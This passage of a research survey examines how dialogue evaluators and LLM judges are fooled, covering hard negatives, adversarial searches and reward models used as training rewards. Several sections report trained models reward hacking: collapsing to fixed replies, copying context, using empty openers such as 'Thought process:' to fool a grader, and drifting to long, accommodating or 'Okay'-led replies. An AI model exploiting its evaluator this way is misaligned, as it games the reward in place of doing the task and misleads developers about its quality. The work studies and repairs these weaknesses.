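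To write the hard negatives, the annotators picked words from the context and used either those words or related ones. A related word could be a synonym, an antonym, a homonym or a word that often appears alongside the original, such as "flexibility" for a conversation about acrobatics. Two other annotators then removed or rewrote anything that might pass as a reasonable response, and one more person made a final check. These checks seem to have worked. Gupta and colleagues had three annotators examine 500 of the hard negatives, and only two of the responses were acceptable.

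The researchers trained four evaluators on the relevant responses and random negatives, then tested them on new contexts. BERT+DNN is a small network on top of fixed word vectors from BERT, a pretrained language model. RUBER and RUBER-Large are versions of RUBER's unreferenced part with 34 million and 236 million parameters. DEB, with 110 million, is a BERT model that reads the context and the response together. All figures are percentages:

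| Evaluator | Accuracy with random negatives | Accuracy with hard negatives | Relevant responses accepted | Random negatives accepted | Hard negatives accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT+DNN | 74.7 | 60.1 | 93.5 | 44 | 73 |
| RUBER | 78.2 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 21 | 48 |
| RUBER-Large | 82.4 | 68.9 | 81.7 | 17 | 44 |
| DEB | 88.3 | 66.8 | 87.9 | 11 | 54 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. Each test has as many relevant responses as irrelevant ones, so accuracy is the average of the share of relevant responses accepted and the share of irrelevant ones rejected. For DEB, this gives a 45.6% rejection rate for hard negatives, which matches the rate the researchers report. They write that the models accept most hard negatives, but by this calculation only BERT+DNN and DEB do.

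Both tests use the same relevant responses, so the whole loss of accuracy comes from irrelevant responses that the evaluators accept. In a test with 500 relevant and 500 irrelevant responses, DEB would wrongly accept about 57 of the irrelevant ones if they were random negatives, and about 272 if they were hard negatives. Since both kinds are irrelevant, the difference is good evidence of a preference for overlap.

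### What DEB's pretraining changed

DEB first trained on 654 million pairs of contexts and real responses from Reddit, with an equal number of random negatives. It also learned to predict hidden words. The researchers tested the model at each stage:

| Stage | Accuracy with random negatives | Accuracy with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 72.7 | 58.1 |
| After Reddit | 84.2 | 59.8 |
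| After DailyDialog++ with random negatives | 88.3 | 66.8 |

The Reddit stage added 11.5 points with random negatives and only 1.7 with hard ones. One would expect this gap if overlap is the problem, because the bad examples from Reddit also came from other conversations. Training on more data of this kind reinforces the same shortcut.

Before DEB was trained on DailyDialog++, its internal vectors for relevant responses to the same context lay close together, with an average conicity of 0.89. Adding the random negatives lowered conicity to 0.59, but adding the hard negatives lowered it only to 0.74, so the model had placed the hard negatives much nearer to the relevant responses than the random ones.

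Pretraining on Reddit raised DEB's Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.30 to 0.52 on 500 responses from five dialogue systems. RUBER-Large had a correlation of only 0.26, yet was two points more accurate than DEB with hard negatives. Someone who compared only the correlations would choose DEB without learning that it accepts more than half of the hard negatives.

### Training on hard negatives

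The obvious repair is to put hard negatives into the training data. These are the accuracies, in per cent, after training on each kind of negative, with the result for random negatives first and hard negatives second:

| Evaluator | Trained on random | Trained on hard | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT+DNN | 74.7 / 60.1 | 60.5 / 87.7 | 73.9 / 86.6 |
| RUBER | 78.2 / 65.0 | 70.8 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 83.9 |
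| RUBER-Large | 82.4 / 68.9 | 64.0 / 90.5 | 79.9 / 86.5 |
| DEB | 88.3 / 66.8 | 86.2 / 82.0 | 88.7 / 92.7 |

Training on hard negatives alone makes every evaluator worse at rejecting random ones, which ought to be easier. This may be because evaluators learn to treat a lack of word overlap with the context as a sign of quality. In the invented figures from the push-ups example, 80% of real responses and 90% of hard negatives share a word with the context, so responses without a shared word are twice as common among the real ones (20% against 10%). An evaluator that relies on this difference will accept nearly all random negatives. BERT+DNN and RUBER-Large, which fell to 60.5% and 64.0%, may have learned something similar.

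Training on both random and hard negatives avoids most of this loss, but all four evaluators then become more accurate on the hard negatives than on the random ones, even though annotators designed the hard ones to be difficult. The evaluators may therefore be recognising how these annotators write rather than judging relevance. One possible clue is length, since the hard negatives average 13.8 words and the relevant responses 10.1.

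DEB's rapid improvement also fits this suspicion. Adding just 1% of the hard negatives, about 500 responses, raised the share that DEB rejects from 45.6% to 70.9%. DEB may have quickly found a simple clue, or it may already have been able to judge relevance and needed only a few examples to start doing so. A classifier that sees only the response would help decide between these explanations. It can't judge relevance without the context, so any accuracy above 50% would have to come from such clues.

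### Hard negatives made by machine

Human-written hard negatives are expensive, so several groups have tried to generate them automatically. Gupta and colleagues sorted the mistakes in irrelevant but similar-looking responses into seven types: wrong people or things, wrong times, contradictory or extraneous details, the wrong speaker, failure to address the context, the wrong tone or kind of reply, and poor language. They then built two generators to produce such mistakes.

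The mask-and-fill method takes either a real response, a turn from the context, or a similar response from elsewhere, and blanks out at least two stretches of it. A GPT-2 model then fills the blanks as if the response belonged to a random conversation. In one example, someone asks a guest about a hotel stay, and the resulting response is "I enjoyed a lot at the marriage." To avoid producing good responses by accident, the method excludes the original words and makes the words most closely related to them a hundred times less likely.

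The keyword-guided method writes a new response using one to three keywords from the true context, again as if for a random conversation. For the context "How long did it take you to get your license?", it produced "We will bring our license and documents." In the Key-sem version, each keyword has a 50% chance of being replaced by a related word, such as "holidays" for "christmas".

Gupta and colleagues trained BERT evaluators on random negatives plus one further kind. They tested them on DailyDialog++ and on 1,500 human ratings of other DailyDialog responses:

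| Added negatives | Accuracy with hard negatives (%) | Accuracy with random negatives (%) | Spearman correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 89.3 | 0.31 |
| Good responses edited by rule | 77.2 | 88.6 | 0.39 |
| Responses found by word search | 84.4 | 87.7 | 0.35 |
| Mask-and-fill | 87.5 | 88.3 | 0.36 |
| Key-sem | 87.0 | 89.3 | 0.40 |
| Human-written hard negatives | 91.2 | 88.0 | 0.37 |

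The word search retrieves existing responses that share words with the context, and it gives about half the improvement that human-written hard negatives do. It also picks up more good responses by mistake. Annotators judged 10 of 500 retrieved responses acceptable, compared with 3 for mask-and-fill and 4 for Key-sem.

Park, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Negative Samples by Manipulating Golden Responses for Unsupervised Learning*, start from the real response and replace the words that depend most on the context. Each word xᵢ gets the score

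log P(xᵢ | c, r without xᵢ) − log P(xᵢ | r without xᵢ)

A BERT model estimates how probable each word in a response is with and without the context. The method replaces words that score above 0.5, meaning that the context makes them at least 1.65 times as probable, with words that BERT predicts without seeing the context. For example, "What's wrong with heading out with Mark for vacation?" becomes "What's wrong? Go out with Mark for dinner." On average, the method selects 27% of the tokens in a response.

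With one such negative and one random negative per context, the evaluator's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.56 on DailyDialog and 0.66 on PersonaChat. With two random negatives, it was 0.48 and 0.58. Choosing the words to replace at random worked almost as well on DailyDialog (0.55) but not on PersonaChat (0.59). The gains may be somewhat overstated, because Park and colleagues chose the 0.5 threshold based on its correlation with human ratings and used a single random seed.

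These gains may not come from less reliance on overlap. Replacing the words that depend on the context tends to remove shared words, so overlap can still help identify the altered response. Training also treats altered responses as no better than random ones, although people rated them 2.51 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.19 for random responses and 4.65 for the originals. This may be one reason the evaluator gives most responses a score near 0 or 1, a fault that Park and colleagues acknowledge.

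Other generators write the whole response from scratch. *Challenging Instances are Worth Learning* (2021) gives a dialogue model a garbled version of the conversation, so that its response picks up some keywords but doesn't fit. *PNEG* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) prompts GPT-3 with a few human-written hard negatives from DailyDialog++ to generate more. Prompt examples from nine contexts worked nearly as well as examples from all 9,259.

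### Whether the repair carries over

If training on hard negatives really removes the reliance on overlap, it should also help with kinds of bad response that the training data lack. Lee and colleagues provide a useful test on PersonaChat. Their models choose the best of several candidates, and in the adversarial version one wrong candidate is a turn copied from the context. None of the training methods uses copied turns deliberately. The figures are the percentage of contexts in which the model ranked the correct response first:

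| Negatives in training | Random candidates | With a copied turn | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.5 | 31.6 | 49.9 |
| Found by word search | 71.8 | 63.7 | 8.1 |
| Written by GPT-3 | 77.4 | 68.4 | 9.0 |

With the copied turn, the model trained on random negatives drops 50 points, while the other two drop only 8 or 9. Hard negatives therefore reduce the reliance on overlap, even in forms that the training data doesn't contain. They don't remove it, though, and both models trained with them get worse at rejecting random candidates. Lee and colleagues list this loss as a limitation they cannot yet explain.

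This fix carries over less well between different kinds of error. Gupta and colleagues found that training on negatives made by rule, such as swapped pronouns and negated sentences, did not improve accuracy on human-written hard negatives but raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.31 to 0.39. They think this is because real systems often contradict themselves or get facts wrong, while the annotators of DailyDialog++ seldom wrote such mistakes.

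Evaluators trained on hard negatives can still underrate good responses that share few words with the context. If someone asks "Will you join us for the concert?", the answer "It is supposed to rain this week" is a sensible way to hesitate, but Gupta and colleagues found that their evaluators tend to score such indirect answers low. Hard negatives teach an evaluator that shared words don't make a response good, but it would need more examples of good responses with little overlap to learn that a response can be good without them.

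### Prompted models and DRE

More recent language models make the opposite mistake on these data. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DRE*, compared four of them with a small model of 66 million parameters that they had trained on DailyDialog++. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts:

| Evaluator | Relevant responses | Hard negatives | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.4 | 91.0 | 75.2 |
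| GPT-4 | 80.4 | 97.4 | 88.9 |
| Gemini | 80.6 | 95.1 | 87.9 |
| Claude 3 | 80.8 | 96.1 | 88.4 |
| Small trained model | 91.8 | 90.3 | 91.1 |

GPT-4 rejects 97% of the hard negatives, more than twice the share that DEB rejected after training on random negatives. But it also rejects about a fifth of the relevant responses, and GPT-3.5 rejects two fifths. The cut-off may partly explain these rejections, since a lower one would accept more responses, both relevant and irrelevant. DailyDialog++ had also been public for years, so the language models' training data may include some of it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

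After training on both kinds of negative, DEB reached 92.7% accuracy, still higher than any result in this table, though the two studies may not have used identical test items. Both DEB and the small model had the advantage of training on hard negatives written by the same annotators who wrote the test.

DRE combines the small model with a language model. During training, the small model moves the vector of a good response towards that of its context and pushes the vector of a hard negative away. It then gives two values for a new response, the distance from the context s_d, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the probability s_p that the response is good. DRE includes these values in the language model's prompt and then multiplies the resulting rating by

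1 − s_d + s_p

With a distance of 0.2 and a probability of 0.9, the rating is multiplied by 1.7. With a distance of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, it is multiplied by 0.3.

On DailyDialog++, adding the small model raised GPT-3.5's Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.42 to 0.69 and Claude 3's from 0.62 to 0.70. The small model reached 0.67 alone, so it accounts for most of the combined performance with GPT-3.5. The rated responses came from test sets of relevant responses and hard negatives. An evaluator that separates these two groups will correlate well with the ratings even if it can't rank responses within either group, and a developer comparing two decent systems needs that finer ranking.

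Zhao and colleagues also tested the small model, trained only on DailyDialog++, on PersonaChat and Topical-Chat. Combined with DeepSeek-R1-70B, it raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.70 on PersonaChat and from 0.67 to 0.69 on Topical-Chat. But GPT-4 had written the hard negatives for both datasets from a prompt that closely follows the DailyDialog++ instructions to reuse words from the context, so the small model was tested on new conversations with a familiar kind of hard negative.

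## Responses found by searching for high scores

Researchers can also search for responses that raise the evaluator's score, then examine what those responses have in common. This can expose flaws that nobody thought to test for, unlike rule-based edits and hard negatives, which test for preferences somebody already suspects. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed because a language model had learned to answer problems with empty openers such as "Thought process:", which the model grading the answers had been marking as correct.

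Searching for high scores also finds flaws for a statistical reason. Suppose an evaluator's score is the true quality of a response plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. If the correlation between score and quality is ρ, a response that scores k points above average is on average only ρ²k points better, and the other (1 − ρ²)k points are error. With a correlation of 0.6, a response that scores 10 points above average is on average 3.6 points better and overrated by 6.4.

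Choosing the highest-scoring response from an ordinary set still helps under these assumptions. But a search that generates new responses can produce kinds that human raters never saw, for which the correlation may be zero or negative. For example, Deriu and Cieliebak found that AutoJudge chose well among five systems' responses but failed as a training reward.

### Blenderbot trained on the evaluator's score

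Deriu and colleagues turned this kind of failure into a test method. They use reinforcement learning to train Blenderbot, a publicly available dialogue model, with the evaluator's score as the reward. For each response r to a context c, training changes Blenderbot's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(r | c) × A(c, r)

Here π(r | c) is the probability that Blenderbot gives this response. The advantage A is roughly the actual score minus the score that a second network predicted. If the predicted score was 0.70, training makes the response more likely if it scores 0.95 and less likely if it scores 0.50.

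Deriu and colleagues tested six evaluators on three datasets, which made 18 combinations. The evaluators were the two parts of USR, the combined USR score, MAUDE, ATT, and BlenderLM, which uses Blenderbot's own language model to score responses. Each combination had ten runs of 15 epochs, with 500 updates per epoch. The researchers measured the average score on test conversations after each epoch and kept the best result.

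Blenderbot settled on a single fixed response in 13 of them, copied the context in three, and filled a template with words from the context in two. These examples are from DailyDialog:

| Outcome | Evaluator | Context | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied context | USR, retrieval part | A patient describes a sudden pain, and the other speaker asks about recent exercise | The patient's description and the question, almost word for word | 0.999 |
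| Fixed response | MAUDE | Someone asks whether Mr Zhang's superior has given an answer, and he mentions a meeting yesterday | "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" | 0.990 |
| Filled template | USR, combined | Two people discuss changing a PIN and using a cash machine | "i'm not sure if i'd like to", copied words about the PIN, "i'll let you know if i do." | 7.466 |

The combined USR score is not limited to the range from 0 to 1. On Empathetic Dialogues, a response that offered condolences to someone who had just described a successful presentation scored 9.068.

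Deriu and colleagues used simple counts to identify these outcomes. For example, they classified an outcome as a fixed response if more than 70% of the test contexts received the same response. Their rules were inconclusive for five combinations, which they classified by hand as fixed responses. This label is doubtful for BlenderLM on PersonaChat, where the most common response made up only about 1% of the output.

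This kind of search favors fixed responses because a response that scores well in every context is reinforced in every context, while Blenderbot would have to find a suitable response for each context separately. In one run, the share of identical responses rose from 0 to 0.94 and the average reward from 0.78 to 0.92. Blenderbot's language-model loss fell from about 4 to 0.5, and by then it was generating hardly anything new. If this is the usual average loss per token, the drop is equivalent to going from about 55 equally likely choices for each token to fewer than two.

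### How the responses score against human ones

In each cell, the first score is for human responses, the second for the strategy that the search found, and the third for the copied context:

| Evaluator | DailyDialog | Empathetic Dialogues | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval part | 0.928 / 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.891 / 0.994 / 0.996 | 0.927 / 0.977 / 0.925 |
| USR, likelihood part | 0.409 / 0.505 / 0.811 | 0.384 / 0.912 / 0.885 | 0.267 / 0.852 / 0.794 |
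| USR, combined | 7.904 / 7.091 / 9.429 | 7.611 / 7.240 / 9.617 | 7.512 / 7.542 / 8.933 |
| MAUDE | 0.898 / 0.985 / 0.921 | 0.942 / 0.976 / 0.935 | 0.951 / 0.933 / 0.898 |
| ATT | 0.0006 / 0.435 / 0.0002 | 0.120 / 0.731 / 0.054 | 0.0024 / 0.813 / 0.0001 |
| BlenderLM | 0.183 / 0.239 / 0.233 | 0.264 / 0.333 / 0.358 | 0.153 / 0.250 / 0.223 |

The strategies the search found outscore human responses in 15 of the 18 combinations, and simply copying the context does so in 12. USR agreed most closely with human raters in the same study, but its combined score is much higher for copied context than for human responses on every dataset.

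The likelihood part of USR favours copying because it rewards words that RoBERTa can predict from the context. If the response repeats the context, every word that USR hides in the response is still visible in the context, so RoBERTa can predict it easily.

MAUDE gives the question about the car a high score for a different reason. Repeated words lower its score much more than a random response does, so a fluent sentence unrelated to the context can still score high.

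Nobody rated the responses that the search found. Most of them obviously don't fit the conversation, but some could. BlenderLM's fixed response for Empathetic Dialogues is "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?" This is a good response to someone who has just mentioned a misfortune. A system that always gives it is bad, but an evaluator that scores one response at a time cannot detect the repetition.

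Some of the scores for human responses are also uncertain. On DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, five of the six evaluators give human responses the same average score as responses from BERT-Rank, a ranking model. This could happen if BERT-Rank was choosing from a set that included the human response. But crowdworkers rated the two differently (1.78 and 1.84 out of 2 on DailyDialog), so the match may instead be an error in the table. The PersonaChat scores don't have this problem.

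### Where human responses still score higher

Human responses scored higher than the search's strategy in three cases: the combined USR score on DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, and MAUDE on PersonaChat. Deriu and colleagues suggest that the combined score is more resistant to the strategies the search found. However, on DailyDialog it rates copied context 9.429 and human responses 7.904, a serious weakness that the search missed.

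Two of the exceptions also arise because the table scores only the fixed response or template that the researchers extracted, not everything the trained Blenderbot produced. The model's actual responses averaged 8.67 on the combined USR score for Empathetic Dialogues, above the human average of 7.611, and 0.98 on MAUDE for PersonaChat, above the human average of 0.951. Human responses outscored the trained model's own output only on DailyDialog, by 7.904 to 7.65. The trained model's averages are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best epoch by its score on the same test conversations.

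A search can miss a flaw because training can reinforce only the responses that the model happens to produce. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with language models that grade mathematics answers against a reference. They trained another model on the grades, with 256 answers per training step. If the model produces a worthless pattern with probability p and the judge accepts it with probability a, the expected number of rewarded examples per step is

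256 × p × a

A pattern that makes up 2% of the answers and has an acceptance rate of 60% earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that makes up 0.5% earns only about 1.2, even with an acceptance rate of 90%. In the 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, the first pattern to spread was always the one with the highest share of answers multiplied by acceptance rate. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs.

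Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the model beforehand because it almost never produced them on its own. Without this step, the model did not exploit the judge within 300 training steps, although the judge would have accepted many of the patterns. A similar limit may explain why the search against USR's likelihood part on DailyDialog ended with a fixed response that scored 0.505, when copying the context would have scored 0.811. Blenderbot may rarely have copied enough of the context for training to reinforce copying. Finding no high-scoring bad response is therefore weak evidence that none exists, because the result also depends on the model used to search.

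### ATT, an attempted repair

The obvious way to fix the weaknesses a search finds in an evaluator is to train the evaluator on the responses the search found. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried this in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, before Deriu and colleagues published their tests. Their evaluator, ATT ("Adversarial Turing Test"), learns to distinguish human responses from machine-generated ones. It starts from DialogRPT's human-vs-machine model and uses the same pairwise loss.

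Training alternates between two phases:

- **Attack:** A response generator learns by reinforcement learning to raise ATT's score. The phase ends when ATT's accuracy falls below a threshold or the generator reaches a limit on training steps.
- **Defence:** ATT learns to score the generator's responses below human ones. The phase ends when its accuracy is high enough or it reaches its own step limit.

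The process resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator and a classifier train against each other, but Gao and colleagues made two changes. They reset the generator before every attack, because early generators learned to write ungrammatical text and were then hard to train back to fluency. They also kept the responses from all earlier attacks in ATT's training data, so that fixing new weaknesses would not bring back old ones.

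To prevent the generator from using one response for every context, they combined two classifiers into a single score:

s = √(human-vs-machine × human-vs-random)

A response that looks human but doesn't fit the context might get 0.9 from the first classifier and 0.1 from the second, for a combined score of 0.3. The researchers also varied how randomly the generator sampled words.

After about 30 rounds, ATT's accuracy stayed above 0.75 even at the end of an attack. Gao and colleagues then compared it with the classifier it started from and with a version that lacked the two changes:

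| Source of the machine responses | Starting classifier | Without the two changes | ATT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A turn copied from the context | 0.977 | 0.816 | 0.967 |
| DialoGPT, most probable words | 0.807 | 0.544 | 0.877 |
| DialoGPT, sampled words | 0.458 | 0.482 | 0.695 |
| Most successful attacking generator | 0.518 | 0.410 | 0.853 |
| GPT-3, most probable words | 0.699 | 0.780 | 0.857 |
| GPT-3, sampled words | 0.460 | 0.589 | 0.626 |

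ATT outperformed the starting classifier on responses from every source except copying. Its gains on GPT-3 responses are the most informative because its training included none of them. But it still scored 0.626 on sampled GPT-3 responses, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

In later tests by Deriu and colleagues, ATT was the only evaluator that scored copied context below human responses on all three datasets. The repair probably contributed little to this result, because the classifier already recognised 97.7% of copied turns before the repair.

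The new search found a different weakness. On DailyDialog, ATT gave a fixed string an average score of 0.435, about 700 times the average of 0.0006 for human responses. The string begins "! freaking out! one of these days!" and continues with scattered asterisks and repeated words. In one conversation, a person asks for help with an overflowing bathtub, and the trained Blenderbot responds with laughter and a long row of exclamation marks.

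ATT was trained on Reddit, so the very low human scores partly reflect unfamiliar data. Its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.15 on DailyDialog and −0.10 on PersonaChat. Deriu and colleagues did not repeat the search on Reddit conversations, where ATT might have performed better. But unfamiliar data alone would not explain why gibberish scores so much higher than ordinary conversation. Exclamation marks and swearing may be more common in Reddit comments than in a dialogue model's output, so a classifier could treat them as signs of a human writer.

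Blenderbot was also a new attacker for ATT, which had learned to resist one kind of generator that always restarted from the same point. A different model could produce responses that this generator never did.

### AdvEval and a second judgment

A search for high scores finds only responses that the evaluator overrates. It can't find good responses that the evaluator underrates, and it doesn't check whether a high-scoring response is actually bad. AdvEval, the method of Chen and colleagues, adds a second judgment for both purposes. For dialogue, the language model PaLM 2 writes candidate responses and also gives each one a trusted score G, which stands in for a human rating. The evaluator under test gives its own score F. With both on a scale from 0 to 100, the search tries to maximise

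- G − F, to find a good response that the evaluator underrates
- F − G, to find a bad response that the evaluator overrates

The next prompt lists the ten best candidates so far with these differences and instructs PaLM 2 to write a better one. AdvEval doesn't change PaLM 2's parameters, and it needs only the scores of the evaluator under test. For an attack to succeed, G must be above 70 for a good response or below 30 for a bad one, and G and F must differ by more than 40 points.

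In one conversation, a diner asks about a recommended dish, "Is it good?" AdvEval's example of a good response that evaluators underrate is "You'll never eat better." The response clearly recommends the dish but shares no content word with the question. It resembles the indirect answers that evaluators trained on hard negatives underrate.

Chen and colleagues compared AdvEval with rule-based edits and with TextFooler, an existing attack that replaces individual words. The table gives success rates in per cent for 100 DailyDialog contexts. PoE is a trained reference-free dialogue evaluator, and these results are for its larger version.

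| Method | UniEval, good responses underrated | UniEval, bad responses overrated | PoE, good responses underrated | PoE, bad responses overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0 | – | 6 | – |
| Expanded phrase | 3 | – | 10 | – |
| Shuffled words | – | 22 | – | 49 |
| Negated earlier turn | – | 76 | – | 72 |
| TextFooler | 27 | 74 | 52 | 25 |
| AdvEval | 95 | 96 | 95 | 98 |

Results for UniEval are similar on three other datasets, with success rates of at least 92% for both kinds of response. Success rates against PoE were lower with good responses, falling to 72% on PersonaChat.

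AdvEval's advantage is much larger for good responses than for bad ones. Swapping in a synonym gives a response close to one the evaluator already scores correctly, while AdvEval can generate an entirely different good response. For bad responses, negating an earlier turn already fools both evaluators about three times in four.

The second judgment is essential. When Chen and colleagues removed it and searched only on UniEval's score, success rates fell from 95% to 34% for good responses and from 96% to 6% for bad ones. A language model used to generate high-scoring responses often writes good ones, so the search stops before it finds a flaw. Reinforcement learning lacks this safeguard because thousands of updates can make Blenderbot stop writing sensible responses.

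### How reliable AdvEval's labels are

To check the trusted scores, Chen and colleagues had three annotators label a sample of responses as good or bad. For dialogue, the majority agreed with the trusted score on 75% of AdvEval's responses and 85% of TextFooler's. The evaluator may therefore have been right, or at least not clearly wrong, in about a quarter of AdvEval's apparent successes.

Wrong labels matter most for the bad responses. If a quarter of those labels are also wrong, PoE's 98% becomes about 74%, hardly more than the 72% for negating an earlier turn. The rule-based edits may have wrong labels as well, but the annotators didn't check them. AdvEval would still lead on good responses after such a correction. TextFooler's results for good responses are much less reliable, since annotators judged 65% of its supposedly good responses to be bad. For example, it changed "It's a most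 popular dish" to "It's a most popular flat".

Some disagreements may arise because the two scores measure different things. Chen and colleagues chose to test relevance in dialogue, but PaLM 2 is instructed to award up to 20 points each for coherence, relevance, moving the conversation forward, accuracy and appropriate language. In the restaurant example, AdvEval's bad response to "Is it good?" is "I have never had it." This is odd after recommending the dish, but it answers the question and may be honest, so a relevance evaluator that gives it a high score is not obviously wrong.

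PaLM 2 also writes the responses it grades, so the test could miss flaws that PaLM 2 fails to recognize. AdvEval counts a response as a success only if its trusted score is above 70 or below 30, so it doesn't test how well evaluators handle mediocre responses.

Chen and colleagues also tried to repair PoE by adding adversarial responses to its training data. They used 3,649 responses from AdvEval in one version and 3,634 from TextFooler in another. These are the success rates of each attack before and after, with good responses first and bad responses second:

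| Attack | DailyDialog | DREAM | MuTual |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, before | 52 / 27 | 39 / 44 | 39 / 32 |
| TextFooler, after | 9 / 6 | 6 / 3 | 5 / 8 |
| AdvEval, before | 95 / 98 | 81 / 97 | 74 / 99 |
| AdvEval, after | 93 / 98 | 81 / 97 | 74 / 99 |

Retraining PoE on adversarial responses nearly eliminated TextFooler's successes but had almost no effect on AdvEval's. Chen and colleagues think AdvEval's responses are too varied and complex for PoE to learn from. Wrong labels could also have made them less useful for training. If the researchers ran a new search against the retrained PoE, AdvEval could have found other weaknesses. Testing the retrained PoE on the original adversarial responses would show whether it had learned from them.

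### Evaluator scores as a training reward

Ordinary dialogue systems may rarely produce the responses in these tests. The risk is greater when developers try to improve a system by using an evaluator's score as a reward, because training then also searches for high-scoring responses.

Giving the judge a reference response does not necessarily prevent this. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small language model on DailyDialog with rewards from another copy of the same model. The judge compared each response with the human one and awarded up to one point each for similar meaning and for including the same information. The average reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 if the model could reason before responding.

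People rated the responses very differently from the judge. In blind comparisons on 100 examples, they preferred the original model's response to the human one 36.5% of the time. After the model was trained on the judge's scores, they never preferred its response, with or without reasoning. Its responses had become long and overly accommodating, with unnecessary affirmations and details. Training the model directly to predict the human responses raised the win rate to 47.25%, so the data alone do not explain the poor result. But the judge had only 3 billion parameters, and a stronger one might be harder to exploit.

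*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in counselling conversations. The reward came from a model trained on psychologists' preferences between replies. As training continued, the reward kept rising, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and many replies ended with a question that offered two options.

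Starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that receives only one of the system's replies can't detect that the system always does it. Baldo and colleagues therefore tried training on up to four replies in the same conversation, with the earlier ones included in the reward model's input. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and some of the same habits appeared, including packing several questions into one reply.

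Their own method, Dynalize, looks for new habits during training. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent replies with their rewards and describes any undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to encourage. Another model then checks every reply for the behaviours on the current list, and training uses

reward − 0.5 × number of listed behaviours in the reply

This kept the benchmark score at 3.84 late in training, higher than the best score without it. But the method can penalise a habit only once it has started to appear.

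Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model, adding about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so. In each added pair, a reply without the discovered habits was preferred to one with them. Accuracy on the test preferences hardly changed, rising from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a new system on the retrained reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. Most of the habits that emerged this time were new.

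## Reward models and language models prompted to judge

Language models, either prompted as evaluators or trained as reward models, now do much of the scoring that researchers once did with USR, MAUDE and DialogRPT. The best of them match human ratings much more closely than the older evaluators did, but that doesn't show whether they still give higher scores for copied context, extra length or stock phrases.

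### Twenty adversarial responses for each conversation

In 2025, Vasselli and colleagues tested UniEval and four prompted models on 100 conversations from DailyDialog and 60 from Topical-Chat. Starting from the human response in each conversation, a program produced up to 20 adversarial responses in four groups:

- Speaker tags (3 responses): the human response with a label such as "teacher:" in front of it.
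- Static responses (7): fixed phrases such as "Hello", "I don't know, what do you think?" and "fantastic! how are you?"
- Ungrammatical responses (7): the human response without punctuation or function words, reduced to its nouns or to its nouns and verbs, or with its words jumbled, reversed or repeated.
- Repeated context (3): the previous turn alone, the previous turn followed by the human response, or the supplied fact. DailyDialog has no supplied facts, so its conversations have 19 adversarial responses each.

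The attack success rate is the share of adversarial responses that score as high as the human response or higher. One passage in the paper defines the rate the other way round, but its table and discussion use this meaning. The prompted models gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 5. The rates below are percentages, with DailyDialog first and Topical-Chat second.

| Evaluator | Speaker tags | Static | Ungrammatical | Repeated context |
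|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 7 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 76 / 4 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 32 / 5 | 10 / 14 | 11 / 3 | 40 / 20 |
| Mixtral | 32 / 3 | 6 / 8 | 10 / 2 | 43 / 9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11 / 5 | 4 / 9 | 6 / 1 | 48 / 40 |
| GPT-4o | 27 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 0 | 6 / 2 |

UniEval handles nearly every adversarial test except copying. Because its scores are probabilities, exact ties should be rare, so the 76% on DailyDialog suggests a real preference for repeated context, like the one Deriu and colleagues found in USR.

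The reason the rate is only 4% on Topical-Chat is less clear. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that longer responses help, since the human responses average 22.9 tokens there and 7.8 in DailyDialog. But UniEval was also trained to score dialogue on other Topical-Chat conversations. For DailyDialog, the researchers had to remove the supplied fact from one of UniEval's questions and drop its groundedness score. The test doesn't separate these possible causes, so the 4% may only reflect UniEval's behaviour on familiar data.

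GPT-4o usually ranked the human response above repeated context. The instructions may have helped, because they reserve the top relevance rating for responses without "needless repetition", but GPT-3.5 often failed despite them. On DailyDialog, GPT-3.5 failed to rank the human response above the previous turn alone in 41% of conversations, and above the previous turn plus the human response in 55%. GPT-4o failed in 1% and 11%. The second kind of failure is less serious, because the combined version still contains a good answer.

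The stock phrases that worked on ADEM hardly worked on GPT-4o. The response "fantastic! how are you?" succeeded in 2% of DailyDialog conversations, whereas ADEM scored it above the real response in 87% of Twitter conversations. Removing the punctuation from the real response succeeded in 19%, but this barely counts as an error because people in the ADEM study still rated such responses highly.

The overall averages can be misleading because they weight each group equally, regardless of size. On DailyDialog, UniEval and Mixtral both average 23% over the four groups, but only two of the 19 adversarial responses repeat the context. If every response counts equally, UniEval's rate is about 12% and Mixtral's about 15%.

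### Direct and probability-weighted ratings

A prompted model that returns whole numbers often gives two responses the same rating. Vasselli and colleagues therefore also tried a weighted average, F = Σ v P(v), where P(v) is the probability the model assigns to each rating v from 1 to 5. Khalid and Lee had used the same average for their user satisfaction evaluator.

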